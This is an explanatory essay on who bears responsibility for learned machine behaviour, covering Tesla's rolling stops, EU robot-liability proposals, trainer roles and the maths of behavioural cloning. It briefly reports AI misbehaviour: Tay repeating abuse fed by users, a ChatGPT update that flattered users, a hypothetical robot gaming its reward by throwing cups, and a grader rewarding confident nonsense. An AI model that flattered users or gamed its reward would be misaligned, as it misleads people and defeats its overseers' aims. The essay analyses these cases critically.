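# Who is responsible when a machine learns its behaviour, and why learned systems copy their trainers' mistakes

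## What changes when a machine's behaviour is learned and not written?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts itself to examples or feedback, so nobody has to spell out what it should do in every situation. Firms use it to drive cars, read medical scans and answer questions in plain language. It also complicates the question of who is to blame when a machine does harm. When a conventional machine causes harm, investigators look for someone who built or used it badly. But if the machine learned the harmful behaviour, much of that behaviour may come from people who never touched its code, such as the drivers whose trips it copied or the office workers who labelled its pictures. Philosophers have argued over these cases since 2004, when Andreas Matthias claimed in *The responsibility gap* that in some of them nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed.

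### Written rules and learned policies

In the older way of building a self-driving car, a programmer writes an instruction: if there is a stop sign ahead, brake until the speed is zero, then check for traffic. Because the instruction is text, an engineer can find it, work out what it will make the car do, and quickly delete it.

A learned policy does the same job by other means. "Policy" is the field's word for a mapping from situations to actions, in this case from camera images to steering and braking, and a learned policy is one that engineers fitted to data or feedback instead of writing it out. Usually it is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest way to fit one is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. Engineers record what human drivers did, then search for the weights θ that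 make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ loss( π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ )

Here sᵢ is the i-th recorded situation, aᵢ is what the human did in it, π_θ(sᵢ) is what the network would do with weights θ, and the loss is a number that grows with the difference between these two actions. No term in the formula stands for a stop sign or the traffic code. The loss is low when the network does what the recorded drivers did at a stop sign, even if they rolled through it.

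Programmers still choose the network's shape and write the procedure that fits it. But the resulting behaviour depends heavily on what other people feed in, and those people are the system's trainers, whatever their job titles. Some give demonstrations, as the recorded drivers do. Others label examples. The lung-cancer system that Matthias discusses learned from microscope images to pick out cancer cells, and somebody has to supply the right answers for such images. Still others give looser guidance by scoring a system's outputs or picking the better of two, and training pushes the system towards whatever scored well. A system can also learn from a reward, which is a number that a formula or sensor produces automatically, such as minus the time passengers spend waiting for a lift. The system tries things out and keeps what raises that number.

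Two further kinds of influence are easier to overlook. Whoever selects the data decides which drivers the system learns from, and leaving out the bad ones also shapes what it learns. Whoever sets up the practice environment, whether a simulator or a real building, decides which situations the system meets, so a car that never practises on ice has no chance to learn about it.

### Four senses of "responsible"

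A worn brake pipe can be causally responsible for a crash, but nobody blames the pipe. Moral responsibility makes a person a fit target of blame or praise. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and strict liability requires no proof of fault. These three kinds of responsibility all concern something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent harm that has not happened yet, which an engineer has even when every car is running well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) also distinguishes past fault from future obligations, and adds that people often confuse the various notions of responsibility.

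In an example from Matthias, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle drives into a hole. The technician's command helped cause the loss, but Matthias thinks no one would blame the technician, and society absorbs the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. NASA would presumably still have a duty to plan the next drive better. So a person can cause a harm, and someone can pay for it, without anyone being to blame. Matthias's paper mostly ignores this distinction and, according to a footnote, treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the lack of a culprit look more alarming than it should, because a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone was wicked or careless.

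According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of blame share three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. The third seldom decides a case about machines, because engineers are rarely coerced. The debate over learning systems is mainly about the first two, called the control condition and the knowledge condition. The knowledge condition covers what the person should have known as well as what they knew.

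Whether a developer should have foreseen a failure depends on what was known at the time. The encyclopedia entry describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a piece of self-copying code, onto the early internet and saw it spread much faster than expected. Worms were then nearly unknown, so it was reasonable to question whether the programmer had been negligent. A programmer who offered the same excuse now would get no sympathy. Likewise, learned behaviour that a developer could be excused for not foreseeing in 2004 may be a well-known kind of failure twenty years later.

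### From coder to creator

Matthias describes the history of programming as a gradual loss of control. It starts with procedural code, in which a programmer, or "coder", writes every statement and the machine carries them out in order. The coder can inspect the program at any moment and explain how it works, and an observer can check the explanation. Every error is the coder's own, and the coder can find and fix it.

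Expert systems give the programmer slightly less control. They hold facts and if-then rules in logical form, for instance for diagnosing faults in a motor, and a separate search routine works out which conclusions follow. The programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps. Matthias does not think this matters much, because people can still read and correct every rule stored in memory.

Neural networks replace readable rules with a table of weights that no one can interpret directly, so the only way to find out what a network has learned is to give it test cases and observe the results. Matthias adds that trainers may be unable to put into words the distinction they are teaching. For example, they can recognise a smudged letter "e" and label it, and the network learns a distinction that none of them could have written as a rule.

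In Matthias's version of reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error and keeps learning after delivery, so the product is never finished. The example is a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. When a week-long conference on floor 34 changes the traffic, the controller has to adapt, then adapt back afterwards. Test results therefore apply only to the controller as it was when tested. A proof that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum doesn't help an executive stuck on floor 34 while the system is still experimenting. The developer has to allow errors because the system improves by trying things that may fail.

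Genetic methods reduce the designer's role further. A genetic algorithm starts with random candidate solutions, discards the poor ones and recombines the rest over many generations. To get through a maze, each candidate might be a string of lefts and rights, and the designer still chooses those symbols and what they mean. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves programs, and the designer gives up even that control. The last step is autonomous agents, which act out of their maker's sight. A software agent on the internet or a vehicle on another planet may go wrong long before anyone hears of it, so the maker loses the chance to step in.

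By then the coder has become what Matthias's later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), calls a "mere creator of software organisms".

The account is a good list of the ways control can weaken, but it is less convincing as a description of a single decline, because one kind of control can be lost without the others. A company that trains a network and freezes its weights before shipping it has given up readable rules, but it still has a fixed product that it can test for as long as it likes. The account is also too optimistic about conventional software, its starting point. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, ran on such software and massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to early accident reports, and concluded that the blame could not be placed on any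 single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed before machines learned their behaviour.

Matthias's account is also incomplete. He describes control passing from the programmer to the machine and its operating environment, which fits a lift controller that adapts to its passengers. It fits a system trained on demonstrations rather badly, because much of the control over that system passes to other people, some of whom work for the manufacturer.

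### A rolling stop, written and then learned

Tesla has built the same traffic offence both ways. Its "Full Self-Driving" software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In October 2020 Tesla released a version to a small group of customers with a function called "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, sets out the rule in full. The car would pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting if seven conditions held:

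- the owner had enabled the function in the settings;
- the intersection was an all-way stop;
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any one of them failed, the car came to a complete stop.

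Someone at Tesla decided on this behaviour, down to the decimal point. Owners also had a share in it, since they had to leave the function on. Reading the conditions was enough to see what the car would do, and Tesla went over them with the regulator at two meetings in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, to be fixed by a software update that switched the function off. Tesla knew of no crash that the function had caused. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quoted a post in which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, insisted that "there were no safety issues". If the function had killed someone, it would have been easy to argue that both conditions for blame were met.

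In February 2023, after Tesla had deleted the rule but before the learned system arrived, it recalled 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe conduct at intersections again included not coming to a complete stop. The 300,000 lines of code could evidently still produce this behaviour even though no single line described it.

Musk gave that figure in August 2023 while demonstrating the replacement on a live stream. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 12 had "basically none" of the 300,000 lines of C++ in version 11, and no line to make the car stop at a stop sign. Version 12 learned from video of human driving. Tesla's release notes, quoted in Chen's *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, describe a single "end-to-end" network, which goes from camera images to driving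 with no hand-written stage between. Tesla switched city driving to this network first and the rest by the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

During the live stream the car slowed at a stop sign, crossed the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, remarked that by Tesla's data only 0.5 percent of human drivers actually stop. One roll in one demonstration can't prove where the habit came from, but copying is the obvious explanation and Tesla's own engineer pointed towards it. (The car also nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened. That looks like a different sort of mistake, since few of the drivers in the videos can have been doing the same.)

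No engineer picked a speed for the learned roll. Millions of drivers had rolled through stop signs for their own reasons, without meaning to teach anyone. Tesla's staff decided to copy human drivers and chose which clips to copy. They had also counted how often people stop, so they knew about this habit before the system reached customers. The learned roll therefore barely differs from the written one on the knowledge condition.

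Tesla may have deliberately trained its cars to break some traffic laws. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former workers who labelled Tesla's video clips. Some alleged that the company had told them to disregard signs banning U-turns or right turns on red, so that the car would drive more like a person. According to Futurism, one worker said such instructions made the team uncomfortable. If the allegations are right, that worker knew what the car was being taught but had very little control over it, while the managers knew and could have changed it.

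Learned behaviour is harder for the regulator to see. In 2022 NHTSA could discuss operating parameters, but with a learned policy it has to work back from what cars did on the road. It opened a new investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.88 million cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists owners' complaints, crash reports and press coverage as the reasons. That December, in a letter titled *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it would assess whether the system detects signals and signs and responds to them properly.

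Secrecy is a further problem, separate from unreadable weights. In July 2025 a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local reports treated it as ordinary human error. Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal filing in which Tesla had marked driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and blacked out several fields (*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla holds the data that could show what the car was doing. The public record does not settle whether it was running Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot, so the crash is not evidence of a learned rolling stop.

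Removing a behaviour also works differently when the behaviour is learned. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the network to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, but the car in the demonstration still rolled through one. Engineers can add clips of full stops to the training data, remove clips of rolling stops, or put a hand-written check on top of the network. The first two change how likely the car is to stop fully, and only testing shows by how much. *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*, in Insurance Business, reported that clips of cars rolling through stop signs were circulating again in October 2025. Social media clips are weak evidence of how often this happens, and these showed an aggressive driving mode that Tesla had added on purpose.

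Tesla now defends imitation as a standard in its own right. *Article 39*, its safety dossier for approval in Europe, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and lists respect for traffic rules among the "emergent properties" of that learning. It describes this approach as incompatible with rules-based regulation. Tesla also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic. By filing that request, Tesla has adopted the behaviour as its own, even if the network picked it up by itself.

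Under the same dossier, the driver remains fully responsible for supervising the car. American regulators take a similar position. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the agency's statement to Reuters that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". This is clear enough as a forward-looking duty, since the driver can always press the brake. But the driver has no say in what the network learned, except in the odd sense that Tesla trains it on video from its customers' cars.

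## Who is the trainer, and does responsibility pass to them?

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a request for new EU rules on robots, including how much responsibility a robot's trainer should bear. Paragraph 28 of Delvaux's *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) proposed that the more a robot could learn or act by itself, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". It also proposed that the longer a robot's "education" had lasted, the more responsibility its "teacher" should carry.

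Parliament adopted a resolution based on the draft on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Members had dropped the first half of the rule by then. Under paragraph 56 of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a robot's autonomy increases the trainer's responsibility, as does a longer period of training, and autonomy no longer reduces anyone's responsibility. The resolution only asked the European Commission to propose legislation, so neither version became law.

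Suppose a care robot learns mostly by itself, its owner has trained it for two days, and it breaks a patient's arm. Under the draft rule, the manufacturer's share of responsibility is small because the robot is so autonomous, and the owner's is small because the training was so short. That leaves most of the responsibility with nobody to bear it except the robot. Delvaux asked the Commission to consider making robots "electronic persons" that could owe damages, and the final text kept this as a long-term option. But members added that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". Piernicola Pedicini had wanted stronger wording, under which responsibility would always lie with a human and never with a robot (Parltrack, *27 Amendments of Piernicola PEDICINI related to 2015/2103(INL)*).

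The final rule improves on the draft, which would have rewarded a manufacturer for building a machine that was harder to control, but it still assigns responsibility oddly. A very autonomous robot is riskier to release, so whoever decided how autonomous to make it should arguably answer for more, but that person often isn't the trainer. The length of training is also a poor measure, because a firm that spent an extra month training out a dangerous habit would carry more responsibility than a firm that left the habit in.

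### Skills a robot was taught and skills it picked up

Both versions warn against confusing the skills a robot gets from training with those that depend "strictly on its self-learning abilities". Sometimes the difference is obvious. If an owner guides a robot's arm through loading a dishwasher and always puts the knives in point up, the robot will do the same because of its training. If it later discovers that it can finish sooner by throwing the cups in, it has learned that on its own.

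But somebody rewarded the robot for finishing sooner and forgot to count the broken cups. People also gave Matthias's lift controller its goal of reducing waiting times. Other cases fall between taught and self-taught behaviour. A robot that has learned to stack plates may stack wine glasses the same way, and it is hard to say whether the owner taught it this. A neural network doesn't store taught and self-taught skills separately, since both kinds of learning adjust the same weights.

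Ádám Kósa, a Hungarian member, recognised part of this difficulty in an amendment printed in the same set as the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016). He wanted the resolution to state that nobody can predict when a learning robot stops being a simple tool. If there is no such moment, it makes more sense to ask who could have noticed the behaviour and changed it. For the knives that is the owner, and for the cups it is mainly the person who designed the reward. The distinction between trained and self-learned skills helps identify who might be responsible, but it is too unclear to determine how much each party should pay.

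### The trainers of a present-day model

A modern chatbot has many trainers, most of whom never meet, whereas the Parliament seems to have pictured one teacher and one robot. The developer usually begins by training a network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, so everyone who wrote some of that text has shaped the chatbot a little, usually without knowing it. Paid workers called annotators then write sample answers and choose the better of two outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Where software can check an answer, for instance by running code, engineers can use the result as the reward. They can also have another AI model grade answers against written principles.

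Training may continue after that. Another company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the company supplies, and users' ratings can influence the next version.

| Trainer | What they control | What they usually know | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Their own labels, ratings and sample answers | The item in front of them and the instructions, but little about the finished system | Their later work; they can query an instruction |
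| Staff who write the annotators' instructions | What counts as a good answer and how to treat unclear cases | The reasons for the rules, and where annotators disagree | The instructions, and labels collected under a bad one |
| Authors of a published behaviour specification | The stated aims and which of them comes first | What the developer intends, and test results if colleagues share them | The document, though others must retrain the model |
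| Reward designers | What training pushes the system towards | How the score works and some of the ways to cheat it | The reward, followed by more training |
| Companies that fine-tune | The extra examples and the product they build | Their own data and customers, but little about the original training | Their additions; they can also withdraw the product |
| Users | Their own messages and ratings | Their own conversations, but often not whether these will become training data | Very little, beyond complaining or leaving |
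| AI models used as graders | The scores they give, within limits that staff set | Nothing that would make them fit targets of blame; staff can measure how often they agree with people | Nothing by themselves; staff can replace or retrain them |

One person may do several of these jobs in a small firm, while the annotators at a large firm may work for a contractor and never speak to the people who design the reward.

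Writing behaviour specifications is the newest job in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. These show some of what the developer intended, as Tesla's seven conditions did for its written rolling stop. If a model does harm by behaving as the document prescribes, the people who wrote the document chose that behaviour. If it does harm by departing from the document, something went wrong in training or testing, and the writers may have had no part in it. But the document is only a statement of aims, so nobody can find out what the model will do just by reading it.

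Using an AI grader lengthens the chain of responsibility but doesn't remove the people from it. If the grader scores confident nonsense higher than honest doubt, the chatbot will learn to produce confident nonsense, even if no annotator rewarded it. Somebody still chose that grader and could have compared a sample of its scores with human judgements. People also trained the grader, perhaps at a different company.

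### Tay

Developers have less control over users than over any other trainers. Microsoft gave users a great deal of influence over Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl. It put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn human conversation by talking to people. Tay's profile included the line "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets." Within a day Tay was posting Holocaust denial and racist abuse, and Microsoft shut it down.

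*Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) says that Tay at first repeated what hostile users said to it and soon produced similar things without prompting. Peter Lee, who apologised on Microsoft's behalf, did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay had then added the phrases to its vocabulary. If so, the Parliament's distinction is of little help, because the users supplied the words but Microsoft's learning procedure kept them and led Tay to repeat them to strangers.

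Scherer noticed that the press blamed the trolls more than the designers, and had some sympathy with that view. Nobody could write down all the rules of politeness in advance, since they vary between cultures and change over time. A chatbot that can't learn bad things might not learn good ones either. A warning label also wouldn't have stopped people who were trying to corrupt it.

Even so, Scherer thought it would often be a mistake to put most of the blame on the teachers. Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, and a system that takes in so much data may leave no record that a person could use to work out who taught it what. If the bad behaviour comes from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor responsible. Other people may teach a machine something bad without knowing that it is learning from them. Tay's attackers knew what they were doing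 and deserve blame, but that doesn't clear Microsoft. Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, are much harder on Microsoft. They argue that developers can never be confident about how learning software will behave and so should expect surprises, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Lee wrote that the team had built filters, studied a range of users and stress-tested Tay, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared replies on a few sensitive political subjects. Miller and colleagues treat these precautions as a sign that Microsoft knew harm was possible.

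Their principle is too broad if taken literally. A developer who released any learning software would be to blame for whatever it did, however careful the developer had been, and the knowledge condition would no longer matter. Blaming Microsoft for Tay doesn't require such a strict rule. Twitter users knew about trolls in 2016, and a chatbot that learns from whoever talks to it is an obvious target. Microsoft could have foreseen this kind of failure, so the ordinary standard of what it should have known is enough.

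Miller and colleagues think Microsoft should have had people monitor Tay for at least the first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the offensive tweets and the attackers never learned whether they had succeeded. If each tweet took ten seconds to check, one or two dozen people on duty at a time could have kept up with Tay's 100,000 tweets. Microsoft could also have made Tay tweet less.

They propose four duties for developers whose software learns from the public:

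- control the environment in which it first learns, preferably with volunteers;
- accept stronger legal protection for the public, including something like the boards that review experiments on people;
- be open about what nobody yet knows about the system;
- do more testing and filtering than for ordinary software, and wait longer before releasing it.

Their example of a safer design is Candid, a social media app whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the most negative ones. The software published nothing of its own, so if it learned something wrong, it might block a harmless post, but it couldn't abuse thousands of strangers.

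Chatbot developers now usually freeze the weights before release and decide later which conversations to train on. Trolls can't change such a model's behaviour in an afternoon, and the developer has time to review what they sent, so it has less of an excuse than Microsoft had. Well-meaning users can also cause problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users had only rated the answers they were given, and OpenAI had chosen to turn those ratings into a reward.

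### Parents, pets and guide dogs

Parents and pet owners have long had to answer for creatures they teach but can't fully control. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, use such cases against Matthias. Courts sometimes make parents or tutors answer for damage a child causes because they failed to educate or supervise the child properly, even when no clear chain of causes connects them to the damage. Pet owners and factory owners can be in a similar position. For producers, Marino and Tamburrini cite an old principle that whoever gets the benefits should also bear the burdens. Their argument is about liability, and they accept that there may still be no one who is morally to blame.

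Developers, like parents, have to supervise as well as teach, but the comparison otherwise understates developers' responsibility. Parents can't choose how a child's brain works or undo a lesson that turns out badly. A company can design its model, restore an earlier version if training goes badly, and then sell the result to millions of people. Children also grow up and become responsible for themselves, and nobody has shown that a chatbot does. The factory owner is a closer match, because the owner organises the work and makes money from it.

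Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, prefers the analogy of a dog that Jackson orders to destroy a neighbour's expensive furniture. The dog decides how to tear the furniture apart, but Jackson is still responsible because the goal was Jackson's. By contrast, if Smith hires Jones to service a car and Jones doesn't do it, Jones is responsible for a fault that goes unnoticed as a result. Köhler thinks today's machines are like the dog, so their users, designers and manufacturers remain responsible even without controlling the details of what the machines do.

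Köhler's example is convincing about people who use machines to do harm, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for accidents, because Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed. In most accidents with learned behaviour, the goal is innocent and the harm comes from the means, as when a dog runs to fetch a ball and bites a child on the way. Jackson might be to blame for that too, depending on whether the dog had bitten before, how well its trainer had prepared it, and whether it should have been on a lead. The example also assumes that one person sets the goal, whereas a chatbot's goal comes partly from thousands of annotators' choices.

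A guide dog is closer to a modern model, because many people help to produce each. *Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) discusses the philosopher John Sullins's suggestion that credit for a good guide dog belongs to its breeder, its trainer, the developer of the training programme, its user and even the dog. Balogh replies that a dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it, while people engineer everything about a machine, so responsibility for a machine stays with people.

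That conclusion is more convincing than the argument for it. Engineers can know every circuit and every line of the training code without knowing what a network has learned, and a dog owner may well be able to predict more about the dog's behaviour from its breed. The better reason for holding developers responsible is that they can test identical copies of a model as many times as they like before anyone depends on it, which no dog trainer can do.

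A professional dog trainer sees the whole animal and can refuse to hand it over. A company that fine-tunes a model is in much the same position. An annotator is more like someone who rewards a dog without ever seeing it.

### Does the responsibility move, or does it grow?

Responsibility does sometimes pass to a later trainer. Suppose a company publishes a model after careful testing, and a second company fine-tunes it on thousands of fraudulent letters and sells the result to swindlers. The second company knew what it was teaching the model and could have refused. Like Jones, it chose its own aims. If the first company had taken sensible precautions against such uses, it deserves little blame.

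In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) consider whether a designer remains responsible for an artificial agent that changes itself. They imagine an agent controlled by a table. If the agent can't modify the table, they argue, the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table by learning, the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility". In a passage that Miller and colleagues quote, they also hold responsible the buyers of such agents, the trainers of neural networks and anyone who deploys an agent. They say that all of these people, along with the designer, share a duty to avoid harm, and that their ignorance of what the agent will do is a shared failing.

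That is the better starting point, because blame doesn't come in a fixed amount. Compensation does. If the damage is €100,000 and the trainer pays €40,000, the others owe €60,000. So proportions make sense in paragraph 56, which is about liability. But if two mechanics each skip a brake check, and either check would have found the fault, neither is less to blame because the other skipped one too. In the same way, a trainer's carelessness normally leaves the developer's just as bad.

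The problem of many hands is harder when nobody has neglected their task. A thousand annotators might each slightly prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. Each choice is reasonable, but together they produce a chatbot that guesses drug doses and states them confidently. Each annotator deserves almost none of the blame. But the people who ran the rating programme could have looked at the total effect, and somebody should have tested the chatbot on medical questions. If that was nobody's job, the managers who divided up the work made a mistake. The number of people involved makes it hard for an outsider to find who was at fault, but it does much less to excuse the company that hired them.

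Adding trainers to the list can still be unfair if it starts with the wrong ones, because the trainer closest to the behaviour often has the least power over it. Read literally, paragraph 56 would make an annotator who rated answers for two years more responsible than a manager who wrote the rating instructions in an afternoon. It could do the same to the Tesla workers who say the company told them to disregard certain road signs.

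Annotators can do wrong. Someone who mislabels pictures out of spite, or clicks at random to get paid sooner, has both control and knowledge. A developer can catch much of this by giving the same item to several people and comparing their answers. It should also expect careless work if it pays by the item and sets impossible targets. An annotator who notices a dangerous instruction ought to report it, but can do so only if there is someone to report it to.

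A fairer reading of "trainer" in paragraph 56 would be the organisation that runs the training. It chooses the annotators and graders, and can retrain the system when something goes wrong. For most large models that organisation is the developer, so on this reading the rule would pass very little responsibility to anyone else.

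## How does a learned system come to copy its trainer's mistakes?

The organisation that runs the training decides what a system learns from, but it may not notice which bad habits are in the data. The copying is easiest to follow in behavioural cloning, where the trainer is a demonstrator and the system learns to predict what the demonstrator does. One of the method's earliest successes was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. In training, as Pomerleau describes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove the van along a road at about 4 mph (6 km/h) for five minutes while a program adjusted the network's weights to bring its steering closer to the driver's. The network had only five units between its 960-dot camera picture and its 30 steering directions, but it could then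 drive roads of the same kind at 20 mph, the van's top speed. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) report in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the system also drove across North America.

Pomerleau never specified what a road looks like. The network learned to rely on whatever features of the picture matched the driver's steering, such as painted lines on wide roads and the road's edges on narrow ones. If the driver had always kept too far to the left, the van would presumably have done the same.

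### What the loss rewards

Behavioural cloning looks for the weights θ that make a loss small over the recorded situations sᵢ and actions aᵢ. Usually the network computes a probability for each possible action, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of the n actions that the demonstrator really took:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The demonstrator's action adds only 0.11 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.01. Networks are now much larger than ALVINN, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this objective for current robots.

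Suppose a demonstrator meets 100 stop signs that all look alike to the network, and rolls through 30 of them. If q is the probability that the network gives to rolling, the loss is

−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.3, where the slope −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q) equals zero. A network that rolls half the time has a loss of 0.69. A network that almost always stops, with q = 0.01, is the safest of the three but has the highest loss, 1.39, because it is the least like the demonstrator.

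The same calculation works for any number of actions, so the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of actions, mistakes included. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states that, in situations that occur in the recordings, the learner that minimises the loss takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did. Researchers usually call the demonstrator the "expert", which is a little misleading. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that the expert in its analysis "is not assumed to be optimal".

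### From probabilities to actions

At each stop sign, the learner still has to choose an action from its probabilities. It can sample, which means picking an action at random according to those probabilities, and Lazzati and colleagues describe this as the normal practice in robotics. It can also always take the most likely action. Two learners with identical weights can behave very differently if one samples and the other always takes the most likely action.

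| Demonstrator rolls through | Sampling learner rolls through | Likeliest-action learner rolls through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | about 30 | 0 |
| 49 of 100 | about 49 | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | about 60 | 100 |

If the demonstrator makes a mistake less than half the time, a learner that always picks the likeliest action never makes it, which is one way for a learner to outperform its demonstrator. If the demonstrator makes the mistake more than half the time, the learner makes it every time. A setting that somebody chooses after training therefore determines whether the car in the last row rolls through 60 signs or all 100.

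A learner that always takes the most likely action is less safe than the top row suggests. The network can fit different probabilities to situations it can tell apart, so the learner can copy a habit that is rare overall but common in some situations. Suppose 30 of the 100 signs are on empty roads at night, and the demonstrator rolls through 24 of those and 6 of the 70 daytime ones. The total is still 30 out of 100, but rolling is now the most likely action at night, so the learner rolls through all 30 night-time signs.

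Always choosing the most likely action also doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If Tesla's engineer was right that only 0.5 percent of human drivers actually stop at stop signs, a learner trained on unselected clips would stop at about one sign in 200 if it sampled its actions, and never if it always chose the most likely one.

Engineers can also train a network to output a single number, such as a speed, and penalise the square of its distance from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's average speed minimises this penalty. If the demonstrator crosses the line at 5 mph in 30 of 100 cases and stops in the other 70, the average is 1.5 mph, and the car creeps through every stop sign. The demonstrator never drove like that, so the behaviour comes from the engineers' choice of penalty.

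### Inherited error and added error

The creeping car shows that a learner can go wrong in ways its demonstrator never did. To keep the two sources of error apart, let J be a driver's score, here the number of full stops at 100 signs. The learner's shortfall from ideal driving is then

J(ideal) − J(learner) = [J(ideal) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(learner)]

The first bracket is the inherited error and the second is the added error. Suppose the ideal driver scores 100 and the demonstrator 70. A sampling learner trained on only a few trips might score 58, which is 42 points short of the ideal, with 30 inherited and 12 added. After training on many more trips by the same demonstrator, it might score 69, which would reduce the added error to 1. The inherited error would still be 30 because it depends only on the demonstrator, so perfect imitation would score 70.

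Added error can be negative. If the demonstrator rolls through 30 of 100 stop signs, a learner that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action stops at every sign and scores 100, so its added error of −30 cancels the 30 it inherited. If the demonstrator rolls through 60, the same learner stops at none and scores 0, with 60 errors inherited and 40 added.

More data doesn't always remove all of the added error either. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between demonstrator and learner to an imperfect search for the best weights, too few demonstrations, and misspecification. Misspecification means that no policy available to the learner would reproduce what the demonstrator does, so more demonstrations would not fix it. In one of their examples, a human driver understands hand gestures at an intersection,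 but the car's perception does not recognise them.

It might seem that enough data would at least reveal which of the demonstrator's actions were mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a demonstrator who would otherwise act well but, at each step, has a probability η of taking an action from some other source, such as a slip of the hand. They gave the learner a generous advantage: it knows η and what the slips look like. Even so, to match the demonstrator's error-free behaviour from recordings alone, it needs a number of recorded runs that grows like

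(1 − η)^−(H + 2)

where H is the number of steps in a run. With slips in 5 percent of steps, this factor is about 190 for a run of 100 steps and about 32,000 for a run of 200. Sriraman and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this explosion if it can question the demonstrator during training. Ordinary cloning has neither advantage and simply fits the slips along with everything else. The model is also a kind one in another respect, since a driver who rolls through stop signs out of habit isn't slipping at random.

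### How small errors add up

ALVINN's driver was good at keeping the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of a van recovering after drifting towards the edge. When the network drove for itself, it sometimes drifted and had not been shown how to recover. Pomerleau solved this with software that shifted and rotated each camera picture to make 14 more, as if the van were slightly out of place, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. Fourteen out of every fifteen new training examples therefore came from Pomerleau's geometry and not directly from the driver, so an error in the geometry would also have become part of the van's driving.

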